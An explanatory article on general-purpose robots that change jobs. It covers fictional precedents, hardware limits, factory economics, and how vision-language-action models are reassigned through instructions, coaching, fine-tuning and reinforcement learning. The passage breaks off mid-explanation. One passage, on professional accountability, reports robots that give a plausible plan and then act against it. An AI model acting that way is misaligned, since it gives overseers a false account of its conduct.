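# General-purpose robots that change professions: how they work, where their competence ends, and how they can be made safe

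## A robot for every profession: the idea and its history

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many kinds of work with one body and one control system. Most working robots are much narrower. An engineer sets one up for a single operation, such as welding a seam, and the robot repeats it for as long as the production line runs. Robot makers now want machines that can change jobs, so that a robot that sorts parcels this year could carry supplies in a hospital next year with new software, training data or just new instructions.

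Science fiction has a more ambitious version of the idea in the versadroid, an android that can take up any profession on demand, such as astrophysics, surgery or law. No such machine exists, but it is a useful starting point because it combines three assumptions that are easy to miss in a single character. The first is that one body can do the physical work of every profession. The second is that expertise can be stored apart from the people who acquired it and loaded into a machine. The third is that the machine is fully competent as soon as the loading ends, with no apprenticeship and no trial in the new workplace. Any of these could be true while the others are false. Hospitals do not make the third assumption even about people, since a qualified doctor who wants to become a surgeon operates under supervision for years.

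### From *R.U.R.* to *The Caves of Steel*

The wish for an artificial worker is much older than the technology. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots*, Aristotle regarded the moving tripods that the god Hephaestus builds in the *Iliad* as prototypes of a working class that could replace slaves. In 1834 Mark Drinkwater published a verse utopia in which "androides", machines in human form, do all the heavy labour. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Androids* lists it as possibly the first work of fiction to use the term.

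Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning statute labour. The play is about slavery, class and social revolution. In it, manufacturers grow robots in vats, rather than building them as machines, and mass-produce them as slaves. Later writers mostly kept "robot" for machines and "android" for artificial people made of organic material, though usage has never been strict. The versadroid is an android only in the loose sense of a machine built like a person. *R.U.R.* contributed the idea of the worker as a factory product, which a buyer could acquire in quantity without hiring anyone.

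Later stories gave robots skilled occupations. In Asimov's "Evidence" (1946), a robot politician does the job far better than the man he replaces. Alfred Bester's "Fondly Fahrenheit" (1954) comes close to the versadroid. In it, a playboy whose family has lost its fortune lives on the earnings of a "multiple aptitude android". The android becomes erratic whenever its surroundings pass a certain temperature, and when it goes to work in a foundry, the heat, rather than a lack of skill, leads it to kill its supervisor with molten metal.

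Isaac Asimov's detective novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954) contains an explicit argument for giving such a worker a human shape. Elijah Baley, a policeman with a robot partner, asks a roboticist, Dr. Gerrigel, why a robot should have a head and four limbs. Gerrigel replies that a farmer could buy a tractor, a reaper, a harrow and a milker, each with its own "positronic" brain (Asimov's fictional computing technology), or could buy ordinary machines and one robot to run them all, at a fiftieth or a hundredth of the cost. He then argues that the human body is the most successful generalised form in nature, and so the best model for a machine that must do widely different things "all fairly well". Finally, he points out that a car's controls are made for hands and feet of a certain size, on limbs of a certain length, and that chairs, knives and forks are also made to fit the body. He concludes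 that copying the body is easier than redesigning everything people have made to fit it.

The argument from cost depends on brains being the expensive part of a robot, as they are in Asimov's world. When the controller is software, another copy costs little once a developer has trained it, although every robot still needs sensors and a computer to run it. The argument from tools has lasted better. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) uses it to define a humanoid as a robot designed to exploit human-scale features such as doors, stairs, furniture and tools, and to give signals that people can read. *Using smartphones for low-cost robotics* (2018) also credits Asimov with the argument, but calls it somewhat controversial and dates it to the 1970s, about two decades after the novel.

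The opposing case predates the novel. In two 1943 stories, Anthony Boucher favored "usuform" robots over human-shaped ones on practical grounds. Engineers still make that case. *Large Language Models for Robotics* (2023), a survey, points out that wheels use less energy than legs, that a cooking robot need not hold utensils the way a chef does, and that a production line tailored to one task is often more efficient than a humanoid. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) takes a middle position. It says a humanoid could use a laboratory's standard equipment without extensive modifications, but a mobile robot with capable arms may be more efficient for a wide range of investigations.

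Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear how much work of each kind there is. A human-shaped robot can do many jobs in a building made for people without the cost of refitting it, but a purpose-built machine will usually be better at one job done all day. Gerrigel concedes this by saying only "fairly well", a standard that is reasonable for farm work but too low for surgery.

The novel also contains an early case of *reassignment*, which means giving an existing robot a new job through new code, data, training, instructions or tools. Daneel's makers built him to study human psychology, then fitted him for detective work by adding a single "justice-desire" circuit and leaving the original design essentially unaltered. After about two days of working with Daneel, Baley accuses him of the murder and has Gerrigel test whether he is bound by the First Law of Robotics, which forbids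 a robot to injure a human being. Daneel passes the test, which takes about fifteen minutes. Gerrigel is certain of the result because in Asimov's world a robot's brain can be completely analysed. Engineers have no comparable test for a modern robot whose behaviour comes from training. According to *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), research into how the internal workings of such robots' controllers produce behaviour is still at an early stage.

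### Machines that changed programs but not trades

The real robots that entered industry were simpler. A technician programs an industrial arm by entering a series of positions, which the controller stores and the arm repeats. The technician can switch the arm from welding to applying glue by reprogramming it with new positions and changing the tool on its wrist.

The stored positions are useful only while everything around the arm stays where the technician expected it, so the factory must deliver each part to the same spot at the same angle and keep people out of the way. Cameras and other sensors relax these requirements somewhat, but much of the work in any new job still goes into arranging the surroundings. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that assembly-line robots might better be thought of as automata because they are adapted to specific functions.

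In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the robot of the future to the personal computer, a single machine whose software determines its use. He considered the best computer-controlled robots of the day comparable to the simpler invertebrates, and expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the following decade to make reptile-like senses and movement possible. He thought such robots, properly configured, could do in the physical world what personal computers were already doing with information. The comparison is limited because a word processor receives its input in a format that programmers chose, whereas a robot has to deal with floors, objects and people as it finds them. Moravec's progression from invertebrates to reptiles reflects this difference, since it puts sensing and movement ahead of any particular job.

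Sinha and colleagues define a "generalist robot" as a system that takes in a task instruction, for example in ordinary language, along with observations from senses such as vision and touch, and acts on the world accordingly. Under this definition, a user can give the robot a new job by describing it in a sentence. An arm that replays stored positions does not qualify, even if it has programs for many tasks.

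### Three meanings of "general-purpose"

The phrase "general-purpose robot" can mean a body that can make many movements, a controller that can learn many tasks, or a machine with the knowledge and judgement of a profession. Writers often blur these meanings. Sinha and colleagues, for example, open by imagining that the same system might fold laundry, repair a car or care for a loved one. A capable body and controller might be enough for the laundry, but caring for a sick person also requires professional knowledge and judgement.

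Suppose a robot with wheels, two arms and cameras has been moving boxes from shelves to carts in a warehouse. A hospital buys it to fetch supplies and help patients on a ward. The body transfers fairly well because it fits through the doors, reaches the cupboards and can lift a tray. The controller may transfer too, after some training on how to push a trolley or hand someone a cup. Then a patient who must not drink before an operation that afternoon asks for water. The robot fills a glass, crosses the room without touching anyone and places the glass in the patient's hand. Giving the patient water is a mistake, even though the robot has done the task correctly by every standard used in the warehouse.

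Some dangers don't show in a camera image because they depend on what things are and mean. Avoiding harm of this kind is called *semantic safety*. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that serves peanuts to someone with an allergy. They argue that semantic safety constraints are hard to infer from the positions of objects and impossible to list in full in advance. Some also depend on timing. Switching off a building's electricity is safe during scheduled maintenance but dangerous at other times. Experience from a previous job can also mislead a robot. Nudging a light obstacle aside may be acceptable in a warehouse, but on a hospital ward the obstacle may be a drip stand with a line running into a patient's arm.

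Medical knowledge would help the robot, for instance from a language model that can state the rules on fasting before surgery. But the robot would still have to apply the rule to a particular patient, check the operating list, notice that the name on the wristband does not match the name on the bed, and stop. A language model that answers every nursing question correctly also cannot turn a patient over in bed, because that takes arms and a controller that can adjust to a body that shifts and resists.

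Evidence about one of these properties is therefore little help in judging the others. A film of a humanoid doing a somersault is evidence about its body and balance, and a high score on a medical exam is evidence about knowledge in written form, but a ward manager couldn't decide from either whether to let the robot near patients.

### The basic terms

Engineers would probably start from a *robot foundation model* to prepare the warehouse robot for its ward duties. This is a large neural network trained on many robots and tasks, then used or adapted for particular ones. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings adjusted through training on examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer.

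A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a robot foundation model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. On the ward, the VLA would receive the view from the robot's cameras and the instruction "put the clean sheets in the cupboard". It would produce commands for the arms and grippers, then repeat the process with a new view as the scene changed. VLAs matter for robots that change jobs because the same network could receive a different instruction a minute later.

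If the robot handled the sheets badly, its supplier might try *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on data from a particular job. Here the data could be recordings of sheets being put into cupboards, preferably in that hospital. The supplier might instead let the robot try without this extra training. A *zero-shot* attempt is one made without training on that particular task, place or robot, so a claim of zero-shot performance needs to state which of these was new. For example, a robot that has folded sheets in a hundred laundries and now folds them on an unfamiliar ward is doing a familiar task in a new place. The term does not imply that the attempt succeeded.

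*Teleoperation* is control of a robot by a person at a distance. An operator can use it to record training examples or to take over when a robot gets stuck. Anyone judging a demonstration needs to know whether an operator was involved, because a sheet folded neatly by teleoperation is evidence of what the robot's body can do under human control, not of what its own controller has learned.

### What a profession adds to its tasks

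A hospital could list a nurse's tasks (change the dressing, record the temperature, bring the water) and train a robot on each one, but the list would leave out the decision whether to do a task at all. A surgeon may judge that a frail patient is better off without an operation, or may stop halfway because the anatomy differs from what the scan suggested. A lawyer sometimes serves a client best by advising against a lawsuit. An astrophysicist with a strange signal has to choose between announcing a discovery and spending another month looking for a fault in the detector. Technical skill does not settle these questions, and using it can do harm when the right choice is to hold back. Sinha and colleagues similarly distinguish whether a robot *could* perform a behaviour from whether the people with a stake in it think the robot *should*.

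Professionals also owe duties to particular people, and these duties limit what an employer or a paying customer may ask of them. A surgeon needs the patient's consent. A lawyer keeps the client's secrets, including from people who would pay to hear them. A scientist usually has no client but owes colleagues an honest report, because they will build on it. A robot that expertly carried out every instruction from its owner would have the profession's skills without these limits.

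Asimov worked a conflict of this kind into his novel. Daneel has to carry a blaster to fill the role of a plain-clothes policeman, but a loaded one might hurt someone by accident, so his cannot fire. Baley learns this only after watching him point it at a crowd. The solution protects the crowd but leaves Baley relying on a weapon that does not work, and a human detective who did that to a partner would be expected to justify it.

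Professionals have to give such explanations as part of the job. When a patient comes to harm, the surgeon must account for what happened and why, and may face a claim for compensation or lose the licence to practise. An account is useful to an inquiry only if it gives the real reasons. Sinha and colleagues describe robots that would fail this condition, one that produces a plausible plan and then acts against it, and another that does the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. Even a truthful account from the robot alone would leave the injured patient without a remedy, because the robot has no licence to lose and no money to pay compensation. Before a hospital puts a robot on a ward, it has to decide which person or company will answer for the robot's mistakes.

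## What one body can and cannot do

The warehouse robot in the earlier example kept its arms, sensors and batteries when it moved to a hospital ward, and new software could not improve them. According to Sinha and colleagues, hardware limits how much safety software can provide. For example, a robot that cannot smell cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it. Hardware also limits which jobs a robot can do, so a buyer can rule out many jobs from the maker's specifications before asking how the robot would learn them.

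### Reading a specification

Reach is the distance or height at which a robot can work, and payload is the weight it can carry. The table compares two humanoids with a fixed industrial arm. The figures for Atlas come from Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026), and those for Agility Robotics' Digit 5 come from techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. The arm is one of several in the manufacturer FAIRINO's catalogue. All the figures are manufacturers' claims.

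| | Atlas | Digit 5 | Fixed arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2.3 m | 2.2 m above the floor | 1.4 m |
| Payload | 30 kg sustained, 50 kg for an instant | 22.7 kg, repeatedly | 30 kg |
| Running time | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | 90 minutes | no battery |
| Source | Boston Dynamics | techAU | FAIRINO |

The fixed arm can work only within 1.4 m of its base, while a humanoid can walk to the next machine. A robot can also lift less with its arm extended, because holding a weight farther from the shoulder takes more turning force. LimX Dynamics rates its two-armed mobile robot at 5 kg per arm, but only 3 kg with the arm extended. Atlas can lift at most 50 kg, so it could not lift most adults out of bed, even with software trained for nursing.

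Speed can mean how fast the robot travels or how fast its hand moves. UBTech's Walker S3, a humanoid for factories, walks at up to 2 m per second, according to Faisal's *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (2026). The LimX robot's hand can move at 5 m per second. Neither speed is enough to predict how long a job will take, because a robot also spends time finding the object, lining up its hand and correcting mistakes.

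Makers usually describe positioning by repeatability, which is how far an arm strays when it returns repeatedly to the same point. The fixed arm in the table stays within 0.1 mm, and a smaller FAIRINO arm with a 5 kg payload stays within 0.02 mm. LimX gives 0.5 mm for its mobile robot, while Rainbow Robotics claims better than 0.05 mm for a wheeled robot with two short arms. Boston Dynamics publishes no positioning figure for Atlas. Repeatability differs from accuracy, because an arm can return consistently to the wrong place. A mobile robot also stops in a slightly different position each time and has to find its work again with cameras. Published figures also need checking. OKDIARIO's *China está enseñando en Shanghái un robot hidráulico* found that the Chinese maker NeodraDynamics had claimed a repeatability of 0.05 mm in September 2026 and 0.005 mm in October for the same robot, without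 independent verification of either.

A robot's controller can make it less precise than its arm allows. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks (2025) quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guessed from videos that robots trained on human demonstrations are precise to about 1 to 3 cm. That is enough for folding towels but at least 20 times coarser than the repeatability of LimX's arm.

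A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint can turn or slide. Atlas has 56 and the Walker S3 has 51. FAIRINO's arms have six, which is enough to put a tool at almost any position and angle within their working range. A humanoid uses many of its extra joints for its legs, waist and neck, so a high total doesn't necessarily mean dexterous hands. LimX Dynamics offers one of its humanoids with hands and grippers that have one, four or six degrees of freedom.

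A robot's grip is limited by the shapes and materials its hand can hold and by how finely it can control its force. In a Chinese bearing factory, Leju Robotics' Kuavo humanoids can hold parts with an inner diameter of 80 to 120 mm, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. This took about 15,000 training grasps, during which engineers kept adjusting the grip force and the software.

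Touch sensing lets a robot detect contact, measure how hard it is pressing and, with suitable sensors, detect whether an object is slipping. Atlas has touch sensors in its fingers and palms. Poultney (2026) reports in *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* that Xpeng's humanoid Iron has 1,500 touch sensors. Brooks cites a count of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of one human hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip.

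Battery life limits a job less if the robot can recharge or change batteries quickly. Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine minutes, which Agility says allows more than 20 hours of work a day. Atlas swaps its own battery in three minutes. *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the Walker S3 runs for up to eight hours on a charge, whereas Faisal describes an eight-hour shift with 30-second battery swaps. Either would work in a factory, but a nurse could not use a robot that had to leave to recharge while supporting a patient.

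A hospital would also ask whether staff can clean the robot. Atlas has an IP67 rating, which means it keeps out dust and can survive brief immersion in shallow water. The rating does not cover disinfectants, which might damage seals or the sensors in the fingers. Steam sterilisers run at more than 120°C, but Boston Dynamics specifies Atlas for use at up to 40°C. In an operating theatre the robot would need sterile covers, and staff would have to sterilise its instruments separately.

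### Changing hands and tools

Exchangeable hands remove some of these limits. Digit 5 has a standard mounting plate at the wrist, so a customer can replace a gripper for plastic crates with one for small parts. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Agility's engineers have shown a Digit swapping one set of hands for another in the laboratory. Autonomous tool changes are still only planned.

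Attaching a new tool is easier than controlling it, because the controller needs the position of the tool's tip, the tool's weight and its centre of mass. If the wrist is off by one degree, a tip 10 cm away misses by less than 2 mm, but a tip 30 cm away misses by more than 5 mm. The arm must also carry the tool, so an arm that can lift 3 kg can lift an object of at most 2 kg with a 1 kg tool.

Engineers also have to set new force limits when a robot changes tools. Suppose a robot is allowed to push with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. At that force, a screwdriver tip of one square millimetre puts a thousand times as much pressure on skin as a soft pad of 10 square centimetres. Other tools add hazards that the original hand did not have. A suction cup can drop its load when the vacuum fails, and a blade can cut someone even at low speed. A safety assessment of the robot with its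 first gripper therefore does not cover the same robot with a different tool.

### Legs, wheels and human video

Boston Dynamics promotes Atlas by arguing, as Asimov's roboticist did, that a human-shaped robot can use the workstations and equipment people already have. Brooks quotes the head of Figure, an American humanoid maker, who describes the choice as one between millions of specialised robots and one humanoid that can do millions of tasks.

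The newer argument for the human form is that it lets robots learn from recordings of people. Figure says its robots can learn directly from everyday video of people at work because they see and move much as people do. Tesla has taken a similar approach for its humanoid Optimus, recording workers who wear helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras while they fold shirts or pick things up. If this works, humanoid makers will have a cheap supply of training data that the maker of a wheeled robot with suction cups could not use as directly.

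Brooks predicts that within fifteen years, the robots people call "humanoids" will have wheels, one to three arms and, in many cases, simple two-fingered grippers. He has a commercial interest, since his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but other manufacturers are moving the same way. The Chinese company JAKA makes a wheeled humanoid called Kargo10 and says many factories already use it. With help from engineers on site, JAKA cut the robot's time per container from 105 to 28 seconds, according to UA.News' *China's JAKA Unveils a Wheeled Humanoid and an Industrial Robot*.

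A walking robot can fall on someone if it loses power, while a wheeled one stays upright. Legs are useful where the floor is uneven, and UBTech wants to try the Walker S3 in mines, where it would have to step over obstacles. A hospital with lifts and level floors would gain little from legs, since a wheeled robot can also use the doors and cupboards.

### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Brooks's main objection to the video approach is that it leaves out touch. The approach's supporters point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where large networks learned from huge numbers of examples. Brooks replies that engineers in those fields first put the data into a form that kept the right information. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into short frames and separate it into frequency bands. Those methods grew out of long efforts to record and transmit speech that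 a distant listener could understand. People have no comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back.

Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on this missing information. In an experiment by the researcher Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see her hands. Video of the first attempt would record her movements but not the pressures that guided them. Brooks concludes that robots trained this way will not become dexterous, and that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

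The history of language models is a good counterargument. Many researchers thought that a program would need experience of the world to use language well, and Brooks admits that success from text alone surprised him. A reader of his essay suggested that robots might likewise learn dexterity from enough video, but conceded that nobody has as much dexterity data as there is text on the internet. Another weakness of the analogy is that text contains the words a language model has to produce, while video does not contain the forces a robot has to apply. A network might infer some of them from visible signs, such as a sponge flattening under a finger, but a firm grip and a loose grip on a steel bolt look almost the same.

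Another reader objected that a machine could use other sensors in place of touch. Brooks replied that he did not dispute this and was criticising only the plan to rely on ordinary cameras. His claim is therefore narrower than his title suggests. A robot that learned from both video and force sensors would not refute it.

Later factory results bear on Brooks's timetable more than on this claim. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports on robots from Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, that separate pieces of fabric. The robots must apply enough force to hold the cloth without distorting it. Aitu says they succeed 97 percent of the time with one type of fabric and one category of product, and estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. If that estimate holds, Brooks's ten years will look too long for narrow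 jobs. However, Aitu's general manager calls adapting to unfamiliar materials a key unsolved problem, which is much closer to what Brooks means by dexterity. The Kuavo does not test his claim about video either, because all the model's training data came from people teleoperating real robots, according to Leju Robotics' *Kuavo VLA 1*.

### The economics of a slow robot

The bearing factory, ZhaoFeng Mechanical, has installed 15 Kuavo robots at 15 workstations. According to City News Service, a Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, a skilled worker takes about 15, and a fixed arm can take as little as 10. In eight hours without a stoppage, the arm would load up to 2,880 parts, the worker about 1,920, and the Kuavo between 720 and about 820. A Kuavo would need 19 to 21 hours to load as many parts as the worker loads in eight.

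The robots have come nowhere near that so far. In a year they logged around 1,000 hours and just over 60,000 parts. If both totals are for the whole group, each robot worked less than two hours a week on average, at about one part a minute.

Small and medium-sized manufacturers might still want robots like the Kuavo because they often switch products, and someone has to set up a fixed arm again after each switch, according to City News Service. At 40 seconds a part, the Kuavo takes 30 seconds longer than the arm, so it loses an hour every 120 parts. If it is ready eight hours sooner after a change of product, it stays ahead for the first 960 parts. A factory that makes a few hundred of each product would therefore finish sooner with the Kuavo, while one that makes 10,000 at a time would be better off with the arm.

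But the lines that change most often mostly use people, who can switch to a new part quickly and are more than twice as fast as the Kuavo. A factory therefore has reason to use the robot only if it costs less than a worker or if there aren't enough workers to hire. At current speeds the robot needs about two and a half hours to do one hour of a worker's loading, so it saves money only if an hour of robot time costs less than 40 percent of an hour of labour.

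The hourly cost depends heavily on how many hours the robot works. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) puts the lease of a Digit 5 at about $8,500 a month. A robot at that price would cost about $14 an hour if it worked 20 hours every day, but about $48 if it worked one eight-hour shift on 22 days a month. At the Kuavo's pace, replacing an hour of human work would cost about $35 in the first case and $120 in the second, excluding supervision and repairs.

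A robot's speed matters less when it has to wait for another machine. According to an Agility executive cited by Ticong, a Digit at parts maker Schaeffler's plant in South Carolina loads an industrial washer faster than the washer can clean the parts. A faster robot would therefore not increase output. Robots can also work after the staff have gone home. ZhaoFeng is exploring whether the robots could calibrate their positions outside working hours, which might add two to three hours of production a day on one line.

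The case for a slower robot therefore depends largely on how quickly it can take on the next job, and makers' figures for that vary widely. Boston Dynamics says a customer can adapt Atlas to a new application in less than a day. UA.News gives 57 days for JAKA's Kargo10, though this may be a misprint for five to seven. A factory that changes its products every month could use a robot that is ready in a day, but not one that needs 57.

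## How a robot is given a new job

How long it takes to give a robot a new job depends largely on the method. Sometimes a user only has to type a sentence, while at other times engineers have to collect hundreds of practice attempts and retrain the robot's neural network.

### Programs and skill libraries

A robot that runs a hand-written program, such as an industrial arm that moves through stored positions, needs a new program for each new job. An engineer can read the program and predict what the arm will do, which is useful in a factory, but the method fails when objects vary. Physical Intelligence, which develops robot foundation models, gave laundry as an example when it announced its first model in *π0* (2024). A fixed set of motions can sometimes fold a T-shirt that lies flat, but clothes in a tangled pile crumple in so many ways that the same motions will miss them.

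Engineers can also divide the work into skills, such as opening a door or picking up a folded sheet, and let a planner, often a language model, choose the order. The planner receives the user's instruction, the list of skills and a description of the scene, and returns the next skill to run. A new job then requires only a new instruction, as long as the list includes every skill the job needs.

Some planners score each skill by multiplying an estimate of how useful it would be now by an estimate of how likely it is to succeed in the robot's current situation. Suppose the warehouse robot is standing at a closed hospital cupboard, and both its hands are full of sheets. Opening the door would be very useful (0.9) but is unlikely to succeed (0.1), so it scores 0.09. Putting the sheets down is less obviously useful (0.5) but almost certain to work (0.9), so it scores 0.45, and the robot does that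 first.

The planner cannot supply a missing skill. If the cupboard has a sliding door and the library covers only hinged ones, the robot will stop or pull uselessly at the door. The robot can also fail between skills, for example when one skill leaves it holding the sheets in a grip that the next skill cannot use.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

A VLA replaces the separate skills with one network, so the instruction can influence every movement. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, is a well-documented example. According to Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, it works in a repeating cycle:

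1. The cameras supply up to four views, from the front, from each wrist and sometimes from the rear. Each view comes with up to six frames of recent history, one second apart. The robot also reports the positions of its joints.
2. A vision-language model, which is a network that other engineers have already trained on images and text, turns the images, joint positions and worded instruction into lists of numbers. It has about 4 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts.
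3. A smaller network called the action expert, with 860 million parameters, uses those numbers to produce an "action chunk" of 50 commands for the joints and grippers. On most of the company's robots, a chunk covers one second.
4. A simple controller drives the motors towards the commanded positions. The robot carries out only 15 or 25 of the 50 commands before it switches to a new chunk based on new images.

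The action expert is necessary because vision-language models normally produce words, but Physical Intelligence found that dexterous work needs up to 50 motor commands a second. The paper *π0* (2024) describes an earlier version of this design.

Longer bursts of movement are smoother, but the robot is acting on older images. π0.7 can carry out half a second of movement from one set of images, after up to 127 milliseconds of computing on an H100, a data-centre processor. A person's hand moving at 1 m per second would travel more than half a metre in that time. Some designs wait longer before planning again. In one of the two simulated tests in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), the robot first carries out all 50 actions in a chunk.

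### Learning by imitation

Most of π0.7's training is imitation. Engineers collect recordings of robots at work, many of them under teleoperation, and adjust the network to reproduce the recorded movements. Ai and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of recordings. $a_{t:t+H}$ is the chunk of movements that followed time $t$, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot had recently observed, and $C_t$ is the context (the instruction and anything else in the prompt). Training searches for the parameters that make the recorded movements as probable as possible, given the observations and the context. The formula has no term for success, so a network trained this way copies clumsy movements as faithfully as good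 ones.

Imitation can also fail when people do the same task in different ways. If half the operators reached round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained to predict the average movement would drive the gripper straight into the cup.

π0.7 avoids this with *flow matching*, a method for turning random numbers into a plausible chunk of movements. During training, the computer blends a recorded chunk with random noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording. The error to minimise is

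$$\mathbb{E}\,\left\| v_{\theta}\big(\tau a + (1-\tau)\omega,\; o,\; C\big) - (a - \omega) \right\|^2$$

where $a$ is the recorded chunk, $\omega$ is the noise, $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\tau$ sets the blend, from pure noise at 0 to the pure recording at 1. Apart from a change of sign and a weighting factor, this is the loss that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, give for an earlier model in the series.

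When the robot is working, the action expert starts with fresh noise, a meaningless set of movements, and shifts it in the predicted direction. π0.7 does this in five steps. Different noise can lead to a path on the left of the cup or one on the right, but a well-trained network will rarely produce a path between them. The method in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the robot's last ten movements instead of noise and produces the next ten in a single step.

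Training the action expert could also disturb what the vision-language model learned from the web. Physical Intelligence therefore limits the corrections from flow matching to the action expert. The vision-language model learns about movement separately, by predicting actions coded as tokens, the units it already uses for text.

### Giving the model an instruction

The simplest way to reassign a VLA is to give it a different instruction. No parameters change, and the robot attempts the new task at once. This works best when the task resembles something in the training data. A common failure is that the robot ignores the instruction and does what it usually did in a similar scene. In Physical Intelligence's recordings, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When Ai and colleagues asked for rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, earlier models struggled, while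 π0.7 did much better.

Another problem is that a short instruction leaves a lot out. "Open the fridge door" does not specify where to hold the handle. Ai and colleagues therefore trained π0.7 with a longer prompt that can include four further kinds of information:

- A subtask states the next step, such as picking up the peeler when the overall task is to peel vegetables.
- Subgoal images show what the cameras should see a few seconds later. A separate 14-billion-parameter network generates them from the current view and the subtask.
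- Episode metadata records how long the whole attempt took, how good it was on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake in that part of the recording.
- The control mode states whether commands refer to joint angles or to the position of the gripper.

The metadata addresses the weakness in the imitation objective by letting the network learn from clumsy attempts and failures without treating them as examples to follow. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a completion time shorter than in 85 percent of the recordings of that task.

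Ai and colleagues tested this by sorting their T-shirt and shorts recordings by speed and quality, then training models on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent and on the full set, each time with and without metadata labels. With the labels, results kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell. Without them, the extra recordings could make the model worse. Asking for no mistakes in the prompt makes the robot's movements resemble those in error-free recordings, but the labels don't check its work, so it can still drop the plate.

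The engineers randomly left out parts of the prompt during training so that the model would also work without them. This helps in a new job, where nobody may yet know what a good completion time is. The subgoal images take the most computation, with each set taking 1.25 seconds to generate on four H100s. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, using the previous set.

### Coaching a robot through a task

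A person can also talk the robot through an unfamiliar job. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when π0.7 was told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person told it each step, such as picking up the potato or opening the fryer.

The coaching can then become training data. The record of each session includes what the robot saw, the overall task, the instructions so far and the coach's next instruction. Engineers use these records to train a *high-level policy*, a second network with the same architecture, to give the instructions in the coach's place. They leave the network that produces the movements unchanged. The robot can then work through the task alone. Across five tasks, Ai and colleagues found that the robot performed roughly as well with the high-level policy as with a live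 coach.

Coaching takes little work because nobody has to teleoperate the robot, but it adds no new movements. Telling the robot to pull out the basket works only if the model can already turn those words into a suitable pull. After a long search of the training data, Physical Intelligence found some relevant examples, including two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and data from another laboratory's robot arm. Coaching would help much less with a job whose basic movements are missing from the data, such as threading a needle for a robot that has only handled boxes. The high-level policy may also fail in situations that never came up during coaching, such as a basket that sticks.

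### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

When instructions aren't enough, engineers can fine-tune the model on teleoperated demonstrations of the task, using the same imitation objective. For example, *RoboQuest* (2026) fine-tunes π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, on a set of simulated tasks. The model receives three camera views, the robot's joint state and the instruction, and produces one second of movement at a time. The fine-tuning adjusts all the model's parameters separately for each task, so it produces a different version of the model for each one rather than a single model for all of them.

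Engineers can also leave most of the parameters unchanged. With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they freeze a large table of parameters and train two much thinner tables, whose product they add to it. A 2,000 by 2,000 table holds 4 million numbers, while a "rank 16" adapter for it has 64,000. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* reports experiments on π0.5 that use full fine-tuning in the main ones and LoRA in some others. With either method, learning the new job may damage old skills.

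Fine-tuned robots often fail because small errors compound. The operator's recordings mostly show good positions, because a skilled person seldom gets into bad ones. If the robot's gripper drifts a centimetre off course, the robot is in a situation slightly unlike its training data, so its next movement is likely to be worse, and the error grows. Imitation also limits the robot to roughly the skill and speed of its demonstrators, which is a serious problem when they work through a slow teleoperation rig.

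According to Physical Intelligence, it is fairly easy to use demonstrations to get a robot to succeed half the time, but very hard to make it succeed reliably. Part of the difficulty is that small chances of failure add up over a long task. A robot that replans every half second makes 400 decisions in a 200-second task. If each decision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the attempt, the robot will finish only about two-thirds of the time.

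### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A robot can improve further by practising. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and its training favours those that led to better results. Physical Intelligence used a reinforcement learning method called Recap to train π\*0.6, a version of its previous model. In the conference version of *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune the model on demonstrations so that it succeeds often enough to produce useful practice data. The robot then attempts the real task. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.

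Marking a ten-minute attempt as a failure does not show which movement caused it. Recap therefore trains another network, the *value function*, to estimate how many steps remain before success. Suppose it estimates 400 steps when the robot starts folding a sleeve. Fifty steps later, the estimate should be 350. If it is only 300, the robot has saved 50 steps and its movements have an *advantage* of +50. If the robot has crumpled the shirt and the estimate is now 420, the advantage is −70.

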